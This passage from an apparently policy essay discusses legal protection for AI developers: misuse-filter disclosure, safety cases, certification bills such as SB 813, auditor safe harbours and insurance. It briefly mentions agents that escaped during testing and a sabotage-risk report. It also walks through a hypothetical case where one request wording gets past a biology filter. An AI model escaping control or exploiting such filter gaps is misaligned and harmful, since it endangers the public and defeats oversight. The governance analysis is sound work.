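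Courts would also have to avoid reading too much into an honestly reported miss rate. In Learned Hand's formula, P is the probability of harm that a precaution would prevent. A court could not estimate P from the miss rate alone. It would also need to know how many people try to misuse the model, how many could act on an answer, and how many of those a better filter would stop. The severity of the harm matters too, so a 4% miss rate may be tolerable for a filter that blocks rude jokes but indefensible for one that guards against pandemics.

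### A disclosure that others could check

The table shows a minimum disclosure for the biology filter, using invented figures. The developer could publish the results and give the wording of the test requests only to a regulator or a court.

| Item | What the developer would state | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Help with making or altering a dangerous pathogen, with written rules for borderline cases | Other biologists label a sample of the requests |
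| Test set | 1,000 harmful requests by six biologists and 20,000 harmless ones from hospitals and universities, none used in training | Compare the stored set with a digital fingerprint filed on the day of the test |
| System | Versions of the model and classifier, the threshold, and which layers were on | Run the stored version again |
| Misses | Troubleshooting: 12 of 300 (4%, range 2–7%). Direct requests: 1 of 700 (0.1%, range 0–0.8%). Results for each layer and for all together | Recount, then try new requests |
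| False alarms | 40 of 20,000 (0.2%, range 0.1–0.3%) at the same threshold | Recount, then try new harmless requests |
| Other tests | Every test of this filter in the past year, including abandoned ones | Compare the list with test logs and spending records |
| Date and expiry | Tested on 20 March; valid for 90 days or until the system changes | Compare with the record of updates |

The list of other tests is the best protection against selective reporting. The expiry date would stop a developer from relying on an old figure after loosening the filter.

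A court could make legal protection depend on whether a fresh test supports the published range. Suppose the developer states that its filter misses at most 7% of troubleshooting requests, and an expert tries 300 new requests on the stored version of the filter. If the filter misses 35 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, because that would happen less than 1% of the time at a true rate of 7%. If it misses 24, the developer should keep its protection. A developer could pass this test by stating an absurdly wide range, such as 0 to 50%, but every customer would then see that it knows very little about its filter.

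Lawsuits can take years, so the developer would have to keep a working copy of each version it tested. Good tests are also expensive, because experts may have to write thousands of harmful requests and keep them out of the training data. Small developers could share a test set held by an agency such as NIST, although a shared set becomes less useful each time someone leaks part of it.

Independent testers already follow some of these practices. SecureBio publishes its methods and reviews its own assessments against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent testing. Anyone checking a developer's figures in this way would need the stored system, the original test set and the logs, all of which the developer controls.

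## Safety cases and outside audits as conditions for protection

A judge cannot tell from an accurate miss rate alone whether a model was safe enough to release. Some proposals would therefore make legal protection depend on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer would write the argument, with published failure rates as part of the evidence. An outside reviewer would have to accept the argument, and the protection would end if it failed.

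### A safety case for the biology filter

A safety case starts with a top claim specific enough to be proved wrong and divides it into supporting claims that someone can check. It also lists its assumptions and known defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim. The table shows a short safety case for the biology filter, with invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | With the filter on, a determined attacker has less than a 1% chance of getting enough help to make a dangerous pathogen |
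| First supporting claim | The filter blocks almost all harmful biology requests. Evidence: it missed 12 of 300 troubleshooting requests and 1 of 700 direct ones |
| Second supporting claim | The developer suspends a user after the third blocked request. Evidence: staff posing as attackers lost their accounts and could not open new ones |
| Third supporting claim | An attacker would need at least ten harmful answers. Evidence: biologists tried to plan the work with fewer |
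| Assumptions | Each request has the same chance of getting through, whatever happened to the one before; attackers write much as the testers did |
| Known defeaters | A wording that works repeatedly; a way to open many accounts; a new jailbreak |
| Trigger for withdrawal | The filter misses more than a quarter of requests in any one style of wording, or the model, filter or suspension rule changes |

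The first supporting claim relies on the miss rate. Suppose an attacker sends only troubleshooting requests, each with a 4% chance of getting through, and needs ten answers before the third block to succeed. The chance of that is less than one in a trillion, so a 4% miss rate seems easily low enough to support the top claim.

Then an engineer notices that the 12 missed requests all share one style of wording, which only 15 of the 300 test requests used. The miss rate for that style is 12 out of 15, or 80%. An attacker who discovers it and keeps using it has about a 56% chance of getting ten answers before the third block. Fifteen requests is a small sample, but even if the true miss rate for that wording were 50%, the chance would be about 2%, twice the limit in the top claim. The safety case no longer holds, even though the overall miss rate is still 4%.

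The developer would then have to withdraw the claim until it had repaired the filter, restricted biology answers to verified researchers or found some other way to restore the argument. A law that rewarded disclosure alone would protect a developer that published the 4% figure but left the gap open for five months. If protection depended on this safety case, the protection would end when the engineer noticed the pattern. Legislators would also need to end protection when the developer should have noticed the pattern, because otherwise it could stay protected by never sorting the misses by wording.

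### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Britain's offshore oil industry has used safety cases for more than thirty years. On 6 July 1988, the night crew of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, recommended requiring operators to show a regulator how they would control major hazards. It also recommended taking safety enforcement away from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production.

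Under regulations that followed in 1992, an operator must submit a safety case to the regulator and may not run the installation until the regulator accepts it. The operator must also follow the procedures described in the case. Later versions of the rules also require it to review the whole case at least every five years. Acceptance does not prevent injured workers from suing.

A safety case can also hide danger. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some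 thirty years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, failed to do its job properly, and the Ministry of Defence's own team did not catch the problems.

The Nimrod had a written safety argument, an experienced manufacturer and an outside reviewer, which is roughly what the AI proposals require. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The Nimrod team had made that assumption, and an AI developer whose model has run for months without a known disaster could easily do the same.

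### Safety cases for AI

The UK's AISI has been working on safety cases for AI since 2024. Early examples often relied on an inability argument, the claim that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for this argument, using cyberattacks as the example. The argument is getting harder to make. GPT-6 Astra scored well above the expert threshold on OpenAI's laboratory troubleshooting test, so a developer of such a model has to rely mainly on safeguards.

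*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how that could work. A hypothetical developer asks testers to try to get past its safeguards and measures how much effort it takes. It then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up when faced with that much effort, and how much risk remains. The developer repeats the exercise after release, so the estimate changes as people discover new jailbreaks. The effort is fairly easy to measure, but the number of attackers and their persistence are much harder to estimate. A reviewer could reasonably reject a case because of a poor guess about either.

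Developers have published parts of such arguments. In May 2025 Anthropic released a report on the stricter protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, explaining how classifiers and other measures would keep the model from helping with biological and chemical weapons. That October it published a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR, an independent evaluator, published a review in which it agreed with the main conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning. Anthropic was still publishing risk reports in August 2026. Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches certain danger thresholds, but does not commit the company to publishing the case. OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal report on safeguards.

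In most of these examples, the developer decides whether its own argument is good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal requirement that developers of advanced models hire an independent evaluator, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment of the risk. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential but would otherwise be mostly free to publish its concerns, including any about how the developer had behaved during the review.

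### Private regulators and user misuse

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) is the best-known proposal to reward a successful review with legal protection. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one of them. The body would certify developers that met its standards and audit them once a year. Certified developers would be immune from all tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models.

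An attack through the leaky biology filter would clearly be user misuse, so the victims could not sue a certified developer for ordinary carelessness, but they could still sue for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The protection also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so companies hurt by agents that escaped during OpenAI's testing could still sue. A state could also still sue under consumer-protection law.

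Ball argues that tort law is a bad way to control the misuse of a technology with almost unlimited uses. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to pay for crimes its customers commit with electricity. It is hard to say which harms from the use of intelligence would not be foreseeable. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's figures, only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines.

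The phone company is an imperfect comparison because it doesn't screen each call for fraud or help the caller plan the fraud. An AI developer already checks requests with a filter, and the victims complain that the filter was bad. The point about compensation also counts against the proposal, because the proposal includes no equivalent of the vaccine programme, and half of an award is better for a victim than nothing.

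Ball offers some weaker versions of the immunity. It could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, or no protection. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done the opposite, protecting developers only in the largest disasters. A presumption could also replace immunity altogether, although Ball expects some companies would then decline to join.

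### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California considered a similar scheme in 2025. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the first version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, under which the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a product injured someone or damaged property while certified, the certification would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. That would have protected even reckless developers, which the RISE Act and SB 3444 would not. It would also have protected companies that used the product. The sponsor, Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations.

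The committee's staff objected that the bill would give a company using a certified product a reason not to examine the product's dangers, because then nobody could show that the company had caused harm intentionally. In their example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce, which thought the bill's terms were too vague.

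McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, so, like others of its kind, it would probably have changed little in a negligence case.

The bill no longer contained even the presumption when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore show a jury a good audit, but the plaintiff can argue that it didn't address what mattered.

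Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

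Other states have moved more slowly. Virginia's HB 797 started as a framework for verification organisations, but according to PolicyRisk, the version that became law only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. The governor approved it in April 2026. In Minnesota, a bill to license these organisations went to a senate committee in March 2026, and track.mn's *SF4636* (2026) lists no later action. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 without offering protection in return.

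### Safe harbours for the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, also recommends conditional safe harbours, but for auditors and safety researchers rather than developers. An auditing firm usually has far less money than the developer it examines. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the firm, as could people injured by a model it had approved. The firm might therefore refuse to examine the most dangerous models. Independent researchers also risk losing their accounts when they test a model's safeguards, because companies' terms of use often forbid such tests.

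The proposal would protect people from lawsuits and account suspensions if they tested in good faith, followed published rules, disclosed their findings responsibly and didn't misuse sensitive information. A court could decide afterwards whether someone had broken these conditions and so lost the protection. Developers could promise much of this in their own contracts without waiting for a law.

Brundage and colleagues are wary of shields for developers. They think the case for a shield is strongest for deliberate misuse that a developer could not plausibly have prevented even with the best known methods. They write that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing". Ball is among the paper's many contributors, and so is Weil, who favours strict liability, but contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

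| Design | Who reviews | What protection follows | How it is lost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Private bodies licensed by a government commission | Developers are immune from tort claims over user misuse | Gross negligence, recklessness or deceit; loss of certification; loss of the private body's licence | Proposal |
| SB 813, first version | Private bodies designated by the attorney general | Complete defence to injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct; loss of certification before the injury | Amended in 2025 |
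| SB 813, amended version | The same bodies | Presumption that the developer took due care | Contrary evidence; loss of certification before the injury | Dropped before passage |
| SB 813, final version | Organisations designated by a state agency | None, though courts may consider an audit | Not applicable | Signed September 2026 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Courts, if someone disputes the conditions | Auditors and researchers are safe from some lawsuits and account suspensions | Bad faith or breach of the testing rules | Recommendation |

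### Lenient reviewers and the fees that pay them

If certification brings immunity, developers will look for a reviewer that certifies easily. Suppose any given reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting a weak safety case. A developer that can try five reviewers and keep quiet about the rejections has a 67% chance of finding one that accepts it. Legislators could address this by requiring developers to disclose every reviewer they approached.

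Under Ball's harsher remedy, if a private certifier ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection. This gives a careful company a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But with so few large developers, and perhaps two or three certifiers, revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. Companies would know that a commission might be very reluctant to do that.

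Even a reviewer chosen only once depends on the developer for its fee and for next year's contract. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. For a random group of factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

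SB 813 only partly protects auditors' independence. A verification organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an organisation that wants to be hired again still has a reason to assess the company favourably. Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for factories, because few organisations can test a biology filter well. Paying auditors from a central fund and repeating tests would not require many auditors.

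Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would inspect audits, sometimes by having another auditor repeat one, and could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

Even skilled and honest auditors may not provide enough assurance. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. Auditors at the first level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Immunity based on today's audits would therefore depend partly on evidence that the protected company had selected.

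### Certificates that outlast the model

A certificate describes the system that the reviewer examined. OpenAI's last two system cards were 75 days apart, and if a developer released new models at that rate, a certificate based on an annual audit would have to cover about five of them. The first version of SB 813 let each certifying organisation decide which updates would require a new certificate, so a lenient organisation could have required one for few updates.

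The trigger in the safety case for the biology filter is a better rule, because protection would end when the filter changed or a test crossed the limit. This would need to happen automatically, without waiting for anyone's decision. A coalition of advocacy groups complained that under the first version of SB 813, a developer would have kept its defence while the attorney general was still working to remove its certifier, and even after the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate. If an accident exposed a bad certificate, the people hurt in it would have been unable to sue, because the product was certified at the time.

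If protection expired automatically with every update, a developer might delay a repair to its filter until the reviewer had time to look at it. Legislators could avoid this by letting protection continue for a short period after a change that only made the filter stricter, though stricter filters turn away more doctors and researchers.

### A candid safety case in court

The list of defeaters is the most useful part of a safety case, and the first part a plaintiff's lawyer would read. If the developer wrote in March that a single repeated wording could defeat its filter, and an attacker used such a wording in August, the document proves that the developer foresaw the danger. A developer's lawyers would therefore want to shorten the list, which would turn the safety case back into the paper exercise that Haddon-Cave described.

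The use restriction discussed for confidential reports could help by keeping the developer's written argument and its list of defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) out of evidence, while leaving test results, logs and repair dates available to victims. A simpler rule would remove protection from any developer that knew of a defeater and left it out, which would make a longer list the safer choice. The developer should also have to say which defeaters it has tested and what it found, to keep its lawyers from padding the list.

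Either rule matters only if the protection is worth having. Under the final version of SB 813, a developer gets no legal protection for passing an audit, and nothing in the law prevents the auditor's criticisms from being used in court. The developer's lawyers may well advise against hiring a verification organisation unless customers or insurers ask for one.

### Why insurers need someone to be liable

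One argument against immunity for certified developers is that it removes insurers' reason to reward better filters. A certifier that approves a bad filter risks its reputation and its licence, while an insurer has to pay the victims. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay it all, for an expected cost of $5 million. If a better filter would halve that chance, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $2.5 million to a developer that installs it. If certification makes the developer immune, the insurer expects to pay nothing with either filter, so it has no reason to offer the discount, and only the certifier's minimum standard remains.

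Trout and colleagues give two examples of insurers making an industry safer. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and its standards became widely used. Much later, the Closed Claims Project pooled medical malpractice claims, which existed because patients could sue, and turned them into advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to consider which standards a customer has been audited against, so an audit could lower a developer's premium without lowering what the developer owes to victims.

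A good reply to this argument is that insurers might refuse to cover biological attacks, and then they would not be checking anyone's filter. In the 1980s, as Ball recounts, uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers, among others. Trout and colleagues accept that the largest AI disasters may need special liability rules and government support. That is a reason to cap what a developer owes and provide another source of compensation above the cap, as the nuclear industry's scheme partly does, but not to remove liability for the smaller accidents that insurers can price.

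### The auditors promised for December 2026

The largest American developers have agreed to hire outside auditors without being offered legal protection in return. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines under its voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), each company has until 31 December to set up a safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor. By the end of January the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

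*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. The published commitments also don't specify who may serve as an auditor, what the auditor must see or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review.

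The announcement promises no immunity, presumption or other legal protection, and a voluntary accord could not override state injury law. A developer could still offer its audit as evidence of reasonable care, but plaintiffs could ask for the auditor's findings in discovery. If the auditor had warned about the wording that got past the biology filter and the developer had ignored the warning, hiring the auditor would have weakened the developer's position in court.
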